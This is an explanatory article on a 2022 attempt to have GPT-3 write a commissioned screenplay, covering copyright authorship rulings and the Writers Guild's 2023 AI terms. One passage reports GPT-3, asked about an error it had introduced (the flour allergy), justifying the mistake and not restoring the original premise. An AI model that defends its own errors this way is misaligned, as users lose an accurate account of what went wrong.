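| "Sugar and Spice and Everything Nice" | The man, to sugar |

Only two of the five pitches keep the situation Reynolds asked for, and the title of the first has the wrong person allergic. Follows noticed that this was probably a mistake by GPT-3, but Reynolds found the idea of a woman who is allergic to love funny. A mistake in a list of pitches does no harm, and it can even be the best idea.

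Reynolds chose "Flour Power", and GPT-3 developed it into a story about Hannah, who likes a challenge, and Ian, a gorgeous baker with a reputation for being difficult. The synopsis opens by repeating the pitch, in which Ian is allergic to Hannah. A few lines later, Hannah discovers that he is "severely allergic to flour", and the allergy to her, which was the whole obstacle between the lovers, never comes up again. When Camargo-Molina questioned the flour allergy, GPT-3 justified the mistake with an answer about alternative ingredients instead of restoring the original premise.

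Length can't explain this error, because the entire exchange took up a small part of the context window and the correct premise was available in it. Splitting the work into small requests helps when a story is too long for the window, but this one went wrong within a few hundred words.

Reynolds raised a different problem. Nothing in the story depended on Ian being dyslexic. He told them that "every element that you have in that log line has to be used", just as a gun that appears in a story has to go off. Perhaps Ian meets Hannah because he swaps two digits in his flour supplier's phone number, or perhaps he makes two loaves instead of 20. Either way, the dyslexia would affect the plot, which would give the film a reason to include it.

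Camargo-Molina asked GPT-3 why Ian's dyslexia was an obstacle for Hannah. It answered that Ian says words in the wrong order, that she can't read his handwritten recipes, and that he often misunderstands her. "So it's quite severe, isn't it?" said Follows. When asked for a funny scene that used the dyslexia, GPT-3 wrote one in which Ian mixes up day and night and bangs on Hannah's door in the small hours, so she takes him for a burglar and calls the police. Both answers treat dyslexia as a general tendency to get things the wrong way round, when it is a difficulty with reading and spelling.

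Reynolds improved the scene by having Ian hold a cake when the police arrive. He had also worked out his own version, in which Ian is French, Hannah is American, and neither has a smartphone to translate because it is the 1980s. Hannah's rich boss must have a certain tart for a wedding and sends her to rural France to find the man who makes it. The two have to communicate without a common language, and Ian's dyslexia makes that harder. Reynolds called this traditional rom-com. It is conventional, but each part makes the next more difficult. The allergy disappeared from his version too.

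The session was much like the loop, with ideas, development, notes and revisions, except that people supplied all the notes. Camargo-Molina spotted the problem with the flour, and Reynolds spotted the problem with the dyslexia. In the pair's program, GPT-3 would have had to identify both problems itself. The demonstration therefore left out the step that distinguished their method from a conversation with a chatbot, which is the step listeners would most want evidence for.

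### What Reynolds and August thought of the results

Reynolds enjoyed working with GPT-3, calling it "one of the better development meetings I've had in Hollywood in a while", though he was partly joking about how bad the others were. He imagined a studio executive asking whether the film about a bakery could take place on a whaling ship. GPT-3, by comparison, was quick and stayed roughly on the subject. He said it seemed like another person in the room, and he thought studios would love it as a development tool because it could try out ideas before anyone paid for them.

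He thought the tool would help if "the right people" were asking it the right questions, and that whoever fed it ideas had to be the co-writer. In his view, it was condensing every existing romantic comedy and producing "rom-com speak", while two human writers with different lives would produce two different scripts. His praise was for a process in which a writer like Reynolds does the judging, but the pair had promised their producer a screenplay written entirely by AI.

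John August was much less impressed. In the summer of 2022, Follows and Camargo-Molina shared their screen with him and generated screenplay scenes. August wrote in May 2023 that the scenes were bad, "not even first year of film school scenes". By then he was on the guild's negotiating committee during a strike in which AI was an issue, so he had some reason to be harsh. But he wasn't hostile to the technology itself. The screenwriting software company he ran had made a small investment in Sudowrite, an AI writing tool, after a 2021 demonstration that "felt like magic".

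The two men could easily both be right, because they were judging different kinds of writing. A pitch is about 30 words long, and an experienced writer who reads one starts to imagine the film. Reynolds did this out loud, and much of what was good in the session came from him. A scene has to supply what the pitch leaves to the imagination, including what each person wants and what they avoid saying. GPT-3 could produce a pun like "Flour Power" without being asked and still write a weak scene between Hannah and Ian.

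Follows did not claim the samples were very good either. He told Reynolds, "These aren't the best ideas," and added that nobody could press a button, print a script and fire everyone. He hoped that many rounds of notes would turn weak first attempts into something a producer would want. August may have seen only first attempts from early in the project.

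## Who counted as the writer, and who could own the script

In the announcement, Follows presented GPT-3 as the script's only writer: "At no point is there any human selection, editing or feedback." Under the contract, however, he and Camargo-Molina were the writers. The producer wanted to own the script, but US copyright protects only what a human created, so the more of the script GPT-3 wrote, the less of it the producer might be able to own.

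### The choices people still made

The claim that AI wrote the entire screenplay is easiest to defend if it concerns only the words. The pair say neither of them wrote or cut a line of dialogue. But someone had to set up the program, and most of the decisions that took could affect the story.

| Human choice | How it could affect the film |
|---|---|
| Which model to use | Each model learns from a different collection of text, so it tends towards different stories |
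| What to ask for | The deal was for a feature film, so GPT-3 could not produce a novel or a five-minute short |
| How to word the prompts | "What is the biggest problem here?" leaves the problem open, while "Is the hero likeable?" favours likeable heroes |
| The order of the tasks | A plot built around existing characters will differ from a plot that comes first |
| How the program picks an idea | "Keep the most original" leads to a different film from "keep the most commercial" |
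| How many rounds of notes to run | Each round can move the story further from the first idea |
| When to stop | This settles which version is the script |
| Whether to change the program after reading the results | People can keep adjusting it until they like the story |

A person could make nearly all of these choices without having a film in mind. The organisers of a short story competition influence every entry by setting a word limit, a deadline and perhaps a theme, but this doesn't make them co-authors. Changing the program after reading its output matters more, because the person's opinion of the story can then influence the script.

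The only way to find out whether a story-writing program works is to read its stories. Suppose the pair ran the program, got a dull treatment, changed a prompt and tried again, and did this ten times before they got a treatment they liked. GPT-3 would have generated every word and nobody would have edited any of it, but the producer would still receive a treatment that two people had chosen. They would have been choosing between versions of the program, which affects the story in much the same way as choosing between drafts.

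They could have avoided this by testing the program on practice stories, fixing the code, and then delivering whatever the first full run produced, but neither man described doing so. Any advice they took from the people they interviewed would also have reached the story through the program.

Follows had doubts too. He wrote that there was "no explicit creative input from any human", then added in brackets that the idea was "already up for discussion", because he and Camargo-Molina had built the system that gave GPT-3 its tasks. When Reynolds asked the two men whether every word would be the AI's, Follows began his answer with "Yes and no". It would have been safer to claim only that GPT-3 generated all the text and that nobody gave it an idea for a film. That would still have been remarkable for a feature in 2022, and nothing in the table contradicts it.

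### When the producer gives notes

Even if the program took no other human input, the producer was going to give notes under the contract. The claim of no human feedback could have been true when it was made, if the producer had not yet read anything, but it could not stay true if the deal went as planned.

If the producer found the ending too sad, the pair could paste that note into the program and let GPT-3 write a new one. Every word would still be GPT-3's, but a person would have decided that the film ends happily, which matters more than most lines of dialogue. If the pair rewrote the note as a better prompt, they would add their own judgement to the producer's. They could also ignore the note to protect the experiment, but that would give the producer a good reason not to order the next step. Even a producer with no complaints makes a choice by deciding that this treatment deserves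 a screenplay.

Notes count for much less in law. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a later dispute over an AI image, cites earlier rulings on people who told others what to make. In one, a woman had described her company's needs to computer programmers but had not helped with the coding, and the court held that she was not an author of the software. In another, a home builder had given a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, but he was not an author either. Both had contributed ideas, and copyright protects only expression, which for a screenplay means its particular words, scenes and characters.

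If the producer asked for a happier ending, the claim that no human gave feedback would be false. The request still wouldn't give the producer copyright in the new ending, because it is only an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas.

### "There is no AI"

Follows and Camargo-Molina never settled on a word for GPT-3. Introducing it to listeners, Follows tried "co-writer? Writer?" and then asked Camargo-Molina for help. Camargo-Molina said he thought of it as a collaborator, though sometimes as just the word processor they were using, and described it as "90% my collaborator, 10% is auto-complete on steroids". A moment later Follows said the AI would make all the creative decisions, although collaborators would normally share them.

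Follows also used the word "technically" to make opposite claims about who wrote the screenplay. In the announcement, he said that he and Camargo-Molina were technically not even co-writing it, since no human was contributing anything creative. In the first episode of their podcast, he said they were "technically" the writers, who would get the credit and could hold the copyright. The first claim was about how the text was produced, and the second was about the contract. Follows wondered aloud whether they were the first people to steal credit from an AI.

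In the podcast's own credits, Follows and Camargo-Molina give the software more recognition, listing GPT-3 as a guest on the third episode and as co-composer of the music. These credits require no payment and transfer no rights, so the two could give them without deciding whether a language model can compose.

Follows told Reynolds that the lawyers were probably the first people in the world to work out how to contract writers who use an AI under guild rules. Their answer was "that there is no AI". Follows and Camargo-Molina were the contracted writers, and they gave the producer the copyright.

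GPT-3 cannot sign a contract, be paid or be sued, so the lawyers needed a person to take on the writer's obligations. Much of the deal works on that basis, whoever wrote the script. The two men could promise to deliver a treatment, keep the story secret and not sell it to anyone else, and the producer could hold them to it. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so a producer needs copyright to stop a stranger from using the story, and people cannot create a copyright by agreeing that they have one.

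Follows compared GPT-3 with Microsoft Word, saying that the AI's makers treated it the same way: "Anything you write you own." He was apparently describing OpenAI's terms for supplying the model. A software company can promise not to claim what its customers produce, which removes one possible rival claim to the script. But the comparison fails on the point that matters most in copyright, because people who use Word come up with the words themselves.

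American courts have distinguished between an author and the person who puts the work on paper. The US Copyright Office cites a case in which a man assembled a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. He could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printers only carried it out mechanically. Microsoft Word is like the printers, but GPT-3, as the announcement describes it, was more like a mapmaker whom two people had asked for a map of any interesting place.

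The producer got a copyright only if the two men had one to give. They had one only if they were the script's authors, which they were only to the extent that they had created its expression. According to the announcement, they had created none of it. Either the announcement was wrong in some important way, or the producer was buying a copyright that did not exist in the US.

Admitting to a little creative input would not have secured the pair a copyright, and it could have compromised their experiment. Rewording prompts and adjusting the number of rounds might make "entirely written by AI" an exaggeration but still fall far short of authorship.

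### The human authorship requirement

"Is it yours, or is it the program's? And who owns it?" Reynolds asked on the call. Under US law, the script may have no owner. The lawyers drew up the deal before the US Copyright Office had published guidance on text generators, but the requirement for a human author was already old. Courts had refused to recognise copyright in a wildflower garden, because nature had shaped it, or in anything written by divine beings without human creativity. They had also ruled that a monkey could not sue over copyright. The Office points out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow or widower, rules that make little sense for software.

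The Office applied the requirement to generative AI in guidance dated 16 March 2023, a few weeks after the podcast began. Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting* quotes the guidance's central test, which is whether a work is basically one of human authorship, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In one example from the guidance, a user asks a text generator for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a poem on that subject that sounds roughly like Shakespeare, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compares the user to someone instructing a commissioned artist.

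Follows and Camargo-Molina specified less than that user did. They asked for a film, but say they chose neither its subject nor its style.

In a report published in January 2025, the Office concluded that prompts alone, even when revised many times, did not give people enough control to make them authors, at least with the systems then generally available. *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026) summarises the report as saying that a person can still get a copyright by selecting or arranging AI material creatively enough for the whole to count as an original work, or by modifying it so much that the changes qualify. Follows had ruled out both human selection and human editing.

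The Office had already begun to divide works in this way. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, Kristina Kashtanova applied in September 2022 to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office first registered the whole book, but in February 2023 it limited the registration to the text, which Kashtanova had written herself, and her arrangement of the words and pictures. A GPT-3 screenplay is only text, and the authorship of that text is in doubt.

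None of this prevents writers from using AI. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with the help of AI, and a screenwriter who takes a few suggestions from a chatbot but writes the script does not risk losing the copyright. This deal was difficult because the men insisted that the AI do everything. The producer could have solved most of the problem by hiring someone to rewrite the draft, since copyright would cover whatever that writer added. Even the changes made in a polish might have been the only part of the script the producer could own, but when Reynolds asked whether he would be coming in to do one, Follows said he would not.

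The two men wrote their Python program, so they probably owned the copyright in it. That did not give them copyright in the stories it produced, because owning an AI system is separate from owning copyright in its output. The US solicitor general, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, took this view in January 2026, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from January 2026* (2026).

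### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The solicitor general was responding to Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had spent years trying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. As Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* explains, Thaler named his own AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and said it had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused registration, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the appeals court's decision in force but was not a Supreme Court ruling on AI authorship.

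Thaler described his picture much as Follows described the script, in which the AI wrote "the entire chain of creation, from conception to final dialogue". If the producer had submitted the screenplay with that description of its authorship, the Copyright Office would have had to refuse it for the same reason it refused Thaler's picture. The lawyers avoided this by naming two people.

The D.C. Circuit held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The words "in the first instance" matter in Hollywood, where the legal author is often a company. August (2023) told the Copyright Office in *AI and Copyright* that writers working under the guild's contract do not own their scripts, because they "create works for hire". The law treats the employer as the author of such a work from the start. Reynolds remembered Disney claiming even the doodles that people made on its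 premises, but a person had still drawn them. Under the appeals court's wording, an employer can be the legal author of a work made by a human, but not of one made by a machine.

Follows described an assignment, in which the writers own the copyright first and then sign it over. Contracts often include both methods in case one fails, but both would fail for a script that no human wrote.

*Thaler* rules out GPT-3 as the author of the script but does not decide whether Follows and Camargo-Molina were its authors. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges did not consider this because he had given up the argument at an earlier stage. Follows and Camargo-Molina would need a similar argument to claim authorship. They had not made GPT-3, but they had used it and had made the program that controlled it.

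### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case is closer to that of Follows and Camargo-Molina. He won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he had made with Midjourney. He applied to register its copyright on 21 September 2022, while the two were working on their project in secret. He named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but the picture had been in the national news, so the Copyright Office asked him how he had made it.

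Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney responds to each prompt with four images, so it made about 2,500. He chose one, had the system generate variations on it, chose one of those, and then touched up the details in Photoshop and enlarged the result. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He refused because he wanted to register the whole picture, and he sued in September 2024.

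Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* quotes court papers in which Allen argues that he had "a very high degree of direct creative involvement". Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he also compares his use of AI to using a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had formed the image, because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light.

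The Office replies that Midjourney does not treat a prompt as a direct instruction. Its output depends mostly on its training data and on the random noise from which each image starts. On this view, the 624 attempts count against Allen, because someone in control of the result would not have needed so many. Choosing a favourite from the images does not make a person its author. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* describes the Office as refusing to accept time and effort as substitutes for human creation.

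The camera argument is stronger than that suggests. A photographer at a football match doesn't control the players and may take hundreds of pictures to get one worth keeping, but still decides where to stand and when to press the button, and those decisions are visible in the picture. Allen's prompts may have similarly shaped the overall composition while having very little effect on the details, and the court has to decide whether that is enough.

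Allen's case, however close, hardly matters for the screenplay. Allen knew what sort of picture he wanted, rejected thousands that were wrong and altered the one he kept. Follows and Camargo-Molina said they had done none of this. Their claim to be authors looks hopeless if Allen loses. Even if he wins, they could benefit only by arguing that they had steered GPT-3 towards a story they liked, which would mean withdrawing the claim that made the project unusual, that AI had written the whole screenplay.

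The law firm McBrayer reported in 2026 that both sides in the case had finished their written arguments and expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The case was still pending on 28 May, when another firm, Faegre Drinker, published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

By then another applicant, Ankit Sahni, had gone to court. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that his company sued the Copyright Office in California on 8 May 2026 over an image called *Suryast*. Sahni had used an AI tool to redo his own photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. His case has an advantage over Allen's because he can point to something in the finished picture that came from his photograph. A screenwriter could do the same by giving GPT-3 their own short story to adapt, but Follows and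 Camargo-Molina had deliberately given it nothing to adapt.

### The British rule

British law could produce the opposite result, because under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 a literary or dramatic work that a computer generates without a human author can still have copyright. The law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer generated the work, so it would expire at the end of 2072 for a 2022 script.

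Under this rule, Follows's announcement would have helped the producer, because the more completely GPT-3 wrote the script, the more clearly it would count as computer-generated. The two men were also obvious candidates for the person who made the arrangements, since they had obtained access to the model, written the program and run it. OpenAI, which built the model, and the producer, who paid for the work, could also have claimed that role. In a 2006 case about a coin-operated pool game, an English judge treated the game's designer, not the player, as the author of the images that appeared during play. That decision probably favours the people who wrote the instructions over the person who paid.

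A well-known weakness of the rule is that British law also requires a work to be original, and courts now explain originality in terms of the author's own creative choices. It is hard to see how a work that by definition has no human author could pass that test. In December 2024, the UK government consulted on whether to keep the rule.

A British copyright would have been of limited use to a Hollywood producer, because each country decides under its own law whether a work has copyright there. It might have stopped a rival from filming the story in London, but not in Los Angeles.

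### Why a producer needs a chain of title

Before a company invests in a film, it wants to see the chain of title, the series of documents showing how the rights passed from each author to the producer. For an original screenplay, this can be just a contract between the writers and the production company, and perhaps a transfer to a financier. *Neither artificial or intelligent*, by Marshall, Jones and Barley, calls the chain of title critical in the development stage and says that AI has made writers and producers anxious about it. Its evidence comes from a research project with Channel 4 and Aardman Animation in Britain, so the concern extends beyond Hollywood.

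Distributors usually also require errors and omissions insurance, which pays out if, for example, a writer sues the producer for stealing a story. An insurer asks who wrote the script, where the story came from and whether everyone involved has signed. If the answers have gaps, the insurer may charge more, exclude some claims or refuse cover.

Using GPT-3 creates two separate problems. The first is that somebody else may own part of the script, because a language model can reproduce passages from its training text and the people running it may not recognise them. A screenwriter normally promises the producer that the work is original, and can answer an accusation of copying by explaining how the scene came about and producing earlier drafts. Follows and Camargo-Molina could have produced drafts too, but they could not have said what GPT-3 had drawn on.

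The other gap is that nobody may own the script. A producer can safely film a story without an owner, as people do with Shakespeare, but so can everyone else. Suppose a producer spends $20 million on "Flour Power", from a script that GPT-3 wrote without human help, and it is a hit. The film itself still has copyright, because people acted in, shot and edited it, so a competitor cannot reuse the footage. But a competitor in the US might be free to make another film about Hannah and Ian with the same plot and much of the same dialogue. The producer would have no exclusive right to the sequel either. The Copyright Office requires anyone registering a film based on an earlier work to exclude the earlier material from the claim. If it treated the AI script this way, competitors could see from the registration what they were free to use.

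*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal dispute in August 2026 over who, if anyone, owned Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon stick that became an internet craze. Its creator had made it with seven prompts in an image generator.

While a script is unpublished, secrecy can provide some of the protection that copyright would. Nobody can copy a treatment they have never seen, and the contract stopped the two men from showing it to anyone. This protection would last only until the film opened, but it may be one reason the producer was willing to take the risk, knowing from the beginning that an AI would write the script. If the treatment was no good, the ownership problem would never come up.

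A less scrupulous producer could have registered the script under the two men's names. The Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. Once it issues a certificate, courts presume that the facts on it are correct, including who the author was. An opponent can still challenge the registration, and in 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated one because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work. Anyone challenging this script's registration would have had strong evidence, because Follows had said on the podcast *Authored by AI* that "the AI is going to do all the actual writing".

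Lawyers now advise people who create with AI to keep records. In WilmerHale's *AI In the Public Interest* (2026), Ariel Soiffer, who leads the firm's work on AI deals, stresses documenting how a work came about. Most writers can use saved prompts and marked-up drafts to prove how much of a script is theirs. Follows and Camargo-Molina could have kept a log of every request their program sent to GPT-3, but if the announcement was accurate, that log would have proved that they had written none of the script.

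## From a podcast call to union rules on AI, 2022 to 2026

The guild's rules on AI began partly with a podcast interview. In June 2022 Follows invited John August to discuss the project on the show. They already knew each other from a study of whether a page of screenplay lasts a minute on screen. August thought the scenes GPT-3 generated for him were bad, but he had never seen anyone use such a tool for the work guild members do for a living. Then the two men mentioned that their producer was a guild signatory.

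### August's calls to the guild

The rules a signatory must follow are based on the assumption that a writer is a person. August recalled in May 2023 that he had wanted to know who the writer of record would be, how credit would be decided, and whether such a script could be copyrighted. He raised these questions in the interview and then took them to the guild. In early July he had his first calls with its staff about how the existing rules and definitions could handle such a project.

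The WGA West, the Los Angeles half of the guild, then set up a board committee on AI. John Rogers, a board member, says in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that he was in a group of writers who began studying AI in 2022. The guild added the committee's proposal to its pattern of demands, the list of aims it takes into contract talks. Some members of the negotiating committee wondered if it was too early when the idea came up in November, when ChatGPT had only just come out and very few people had tried it.

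Other guild negotiators gave a different account. At a June 2023 festival panel, reported in /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*, former WGA East president Beau Willimon said AI had not been in the pattern of demands at first. Greg Iwinski of the negotiating committee explained that members had come up at every meeting to say, "you've got to talk about this." Both accounts can be true, since August also describes the proposal as an addition to the demands, and pressure from members may have kept it there once the talks began.

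### How much the deal caused

August had been worried about AI for almost a year before he heard from Follows. After the Sudowrite demonstration in August 2021, he wondered how to keep such a tool in the hands of writers and away from companies that wanted to replace them. He says that seeing it early helped bring AI to the guild's attention.

The 2022 deal was a commission for a feature film under guild terms, and August says it prompted his phone call. Sudowrite, by contrast, was for novelists and fan fiction writers, whom the guild does not represent, and its makers were not asking a studio to pay for a script. The deal also gave the guild's staff a specific case on which to test their definitions. The committee's proposal was about definitions too, although August does not say that its wording came from this case.

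ChatGPT probably mattered more than the deal to what followed. It came out five months before the guild's contract expired, and the guild would very likely have raised AI in those talks even if Follows had never called August. Without the deal, though, the guild might have started studying the issue in December instead of July, losing five useful months of preparation for a negotiation that happens every three years.

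August is also the only source linking the deal to the demand. Rogers confirms that writers were studying AI in 2022 but does not mention Follows or his producer. August wrote his account in the third week of the strike, partly to explain why he was arguing for limits on AI while listed as an adviser to an AI company. His dates fit the rest of the record, but another committee member might have remembered the demand's origin differently.

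### The studios' answer

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services. In March 2023 the guild proposed to the AMPTP that AI-generated text count as neither literary material nor source material. Techyes' *Wga union chatgpt ai tools proposal* describes this as a plan to welcome scripts made with AI tools, so long as writers' credit and pay stayed the same.

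Both terms affect what a writer earns. Literary material is the writing that writers are paid and credited for under the MBA. If AI output counted as literary material, a studio could treat a chatbot's draft as the first script and the human's work as a revision. Source material is what a script is based on. If an AI-generated story counted as source material, the human would be paid a lower fee for adapting it.

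By 1 May the guild's demand was blunter. It began "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", according to the guild's published table of proposals and replies, as quoted by LMU, a Los Angeles university. The guild also wanted to bar studios from using guild-covered scripts to train AI. August wanted the training rule because of what he and his colleagues called the Nora Ephron problem, in which a studio could feed Ephron's screenplays into a system and have it generate a new one in her voice.

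August wrote that the studios refused to make a counter-offer, although the table records an offer of annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. He apparently didn't consider that a counter-offer, which is understandable because the guild had asked for binding rules. The studios told the negotiators that AI was new and they did not want to limit their use of it. According to Fortune (2023), they would have preferred to leave the subject until 2026. Iwinski compared the studios' position to that of a man who is asked why he is holding a can of gasoline and answers that he might need it.

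The writers went on strike on 2 May. AI was a prominent issue among many. The table in WGA (2023) shows that the guild asked for basic pay rises of 6, 5 and 5% over three years, while the studios offered 4, 3 and 2%. The writer and producer Julie Plec, who spoke for the WGA West on Willimon's panel, had some sympathy for executives who asked why they should set rules for something they did not yet understand, but she thought the guild had to insist anyway. Writers had struck over the internet in 2007, when streaming was small, and she felt that the gains from that strike had proved far too modest.

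In their August offer, the studios promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*. The guild acknowledged progress but complained that the studios still refused to regulate the use of scripts for training AI, according to Audacy's *WGA says latest studio offer still falls short of demands*. The strike ended in late September after 148 days. The guild got most of what it wanted on credit and pay, but very little on training.

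### What the 2023 contract says about AI

The contract, WGA (2023), covers AI in a new Article 72, which is about three pages long. The article first states that AI is not a person and therefore cannot be a "writer" as the MBA uses the word, so nothing an AI produces is literary material. The parties applied this to "this or any prior MBA", which includes the contract in force when Follows and Camargo-Molina made their deal.

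The article then considers a company that gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. When the guild decides the credits, it does not count the AI text as source material. The text also can't disqualify the writer from "separated rights", a group of rights the MBA reserves for whoever writes an original story, such as the right to publish it as a book.

AI-written text cannot lower a writer's fee. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) points out that revisions pay substantially less, so without this rule a studio with a free AI first draft would have had good reason to call all later work a rewrite. In Article 72's example, a company gives Writer A an AI screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement for a writer who has had nothing to work from. If it later hires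 Writer B to revise A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, because a person has by then written a script.

On the 2022 scale, a first and final draft together paid about $18,000 more than a rewrite for a film costing under $5 million, and about $51,000 more for a costlier one. Writer A would have gained that much from the rule even without the supplement.

A studio could get around this rule by publishing an AI story online, calling it an existing work and hiring someone to adapt it. The companies promised not to publish AI material to evade the rule, but that intent is hard to prove.

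Companies must also tell writers when they give them AI text of this kind. The guild's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, says this includes AI-generated notes. But the contract ties disclosure to material that the writer must use "as the basis for writing", so a studio could argue that notes don't count. The distinction would matter for the method Follows and Camargo-Molina used, which relied heavily on such notes.

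A company may not make a writer use ChatGPT or a similar program to write, but it may require software that generates no text, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI might endanger the copyright. If it consents, what the writer hands in, including any AI text, "shall be considered literary material".

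That last part is the most important sentence in the article for a deal like the one in 2022. Rogers said it reflected the guild's openness to the future, though he added that every writer he knew loathed AI.

### The 2022 deal under these rules

The terms came too late to govern the pair's contract, but a producer who offered the same contract today would probably comply with them. The producer knew that GPT-3 would do the writing and agreed to it, which meets the consent requirement. Follows and Camargo-Molina were the contracted writers, and Article 72 sets no minimum for how much a writer has to write. On the face of it, ten pages of GPT-3's prose would count as literary material by the two men, who would get the fee, the guild's benefits and any credit.

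The wording covers a writer who "uses" AI "in the course of preparing" something. This clearly describes a screenwriter who asks a chatbot for ten names for a bakery, but much less clearly describes two people who say they contributed nothing creative. If they did not prepare the treatment, it seems to be material that AI produced, which can never be literary material under the same article. An arbitrator could rule either way, though the two men would have a stronger claim to guild pay if they said they had contributed creatively.

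Their lawyers answered in 2022 that there was no AI and the two men were simply the writers. A year later, the guild and the studios agreed to something close to this for writers who use AI with permission. The agreement has a surprising result when someone else takes over the job.

| Who had the AI write the script | What it counts as | Minimum for the writer who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's own staff | Not literary material | A full screenplay fee |
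| A hired writer, with consent | Literary material | A rewrite or polish fee |
| A hired writer, without consent | Unclear | Unclear |

The script could be identical in every row. Suppose the producer disliked the draft and asked Dave Reynolds to fix it. If an assistant in the producer's office had run GPT-3, Reynolds would be the first writer. Because two contracted writers ran it, he would be the second writer and be paid a lower fee, and they could compete with him for the credit.

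He might not even learn where the script came from. The duty to disclose applies to text that AI "produced", and the contract excludes a permitted writer's AI text from that category. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, on the guild's website, describes the duty more broadly, saying a company must disclose anything that AI generated or that incorporates AI-generated material. Everybody knew about the pair's script because they had made a podcast about it, but another team could keep quiet.

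The article bans forcing writers to use AI but does not specify whether writers can voluntarily agree to such a requirement. Nobody forced Follows and Camargo-Molina to use GPT-3, since they had taken the idea to the producer themselves. But once a contract promises a script written by AI, the writers may no longer be free to change their minds and write it themselves.

A producer's lawyers would be more likely than the guild to stop such a deal. Article 72 lets a company reject any use of AI that might weaken the copyright, and a script written entirely by AI would weaken it about as much as any use of AI could.

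### What Reynolds had warned about

On the podcast, Reynolds had told Follows and Camargo-Molina that he thought a studio might ask why it should hire a writer when it could generate a script and then "maybe hire me to polish that", with a credit reading "Original story by AI, rewrites by me". The contract's example of Writer A describes almost exactly this situation, and the guild's answer is good. The studio can still have the AI draft, but it has to pay Reynolds as if the draft did not exist.

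Reynolds's second worry was residuals. A writer can go twelve years without a job and still live on payments from an old film, which may also keep up their health insurance. Reynolds expected that a studio would save millions over the life of a film if it could say that an AI did 85 or 90% of the writing. He thought he would have to write about half of a script before he was entitled to anything. The 2023 terms leave the AI out of that calculation, so if he is the only human writer, no share goes to the AI's draft.

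Article 72 does not forbid a company to generate a script and film it unchanged, in which case no writer would be hired, credited or paid residuals. Follows had predicted a similar problem, in which studios would tell the person at the keyboard, "You are being hired as a computer technician," and so keep the job outside the guild. To prevent this, he suggested that studios agree to treat anyone operating the AI as a writer in the room.

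The guild did not adopt that idea. Under its terms, the technician is not a writer and the script is not literary material. A studio that uses a technician loses its discount once it wants a professional to revise the script. These terms seem a reasonable bet while scripts need a lot of fixing, but they would protect writers much less if studios began to find the first drafts good enough. Iwinski feared that this would happen even with bad drafts, because executives might not care about quality as long as viewers kept their subscriptions.

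Reynolds was also sure that the guild would hate the pair "across-the-board", as car workers had hated automation. Follows protested that he and Camargo-Molina had not invented the technology. In public, the guild has directed its anger at others. Iwinski called AI a "plagiarism machine", and the guild accuses AI companies of mass theft. But the contract it signed lets a writer do roughly what the pair did, if the employer agrees.

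Reynolds expected the studios' lawyers to be far ahead of everyone else. They were at least careful to keep their options open in 2023. Since then the guild has met with every major studio to ask about AI, and an article in its magazine, Written By, reports no evidence so far that the studios are generating scripts or giving writers AI material to work on. This is weak evidence of what happens in private, because the guild depends heavily on what the companies choose to tell it in confidential meetings. Even if the studios aren't using AI in these ways, Article 72 may not be the reason, since doubts about copyright would have the same effect.

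### Training, and the 2026 contract

The 2023 contract did not resolve the Nora Ephron problem. As Fortune noted, it did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The guild and the companies reserved their legal rights and agreed to meet at least twice a year if the guild asked. Writers cannot easily sue over the training themselves, because the studios usually own the copyright in the writers' scripts.

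This put the guild in what Rogers called a "weird alignment" with the companies it had just been striking against, because AI developers had copied the studios' scripts without permission too. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, telling them to act against the theft. It has also backed bills in Congress and California on disclosing training data. On 29 and 30 October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. The guild needs these measures because it has no contract with the companies that build the models, as August told the Federal Trade Commission a week after the strike (*Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, 2023).

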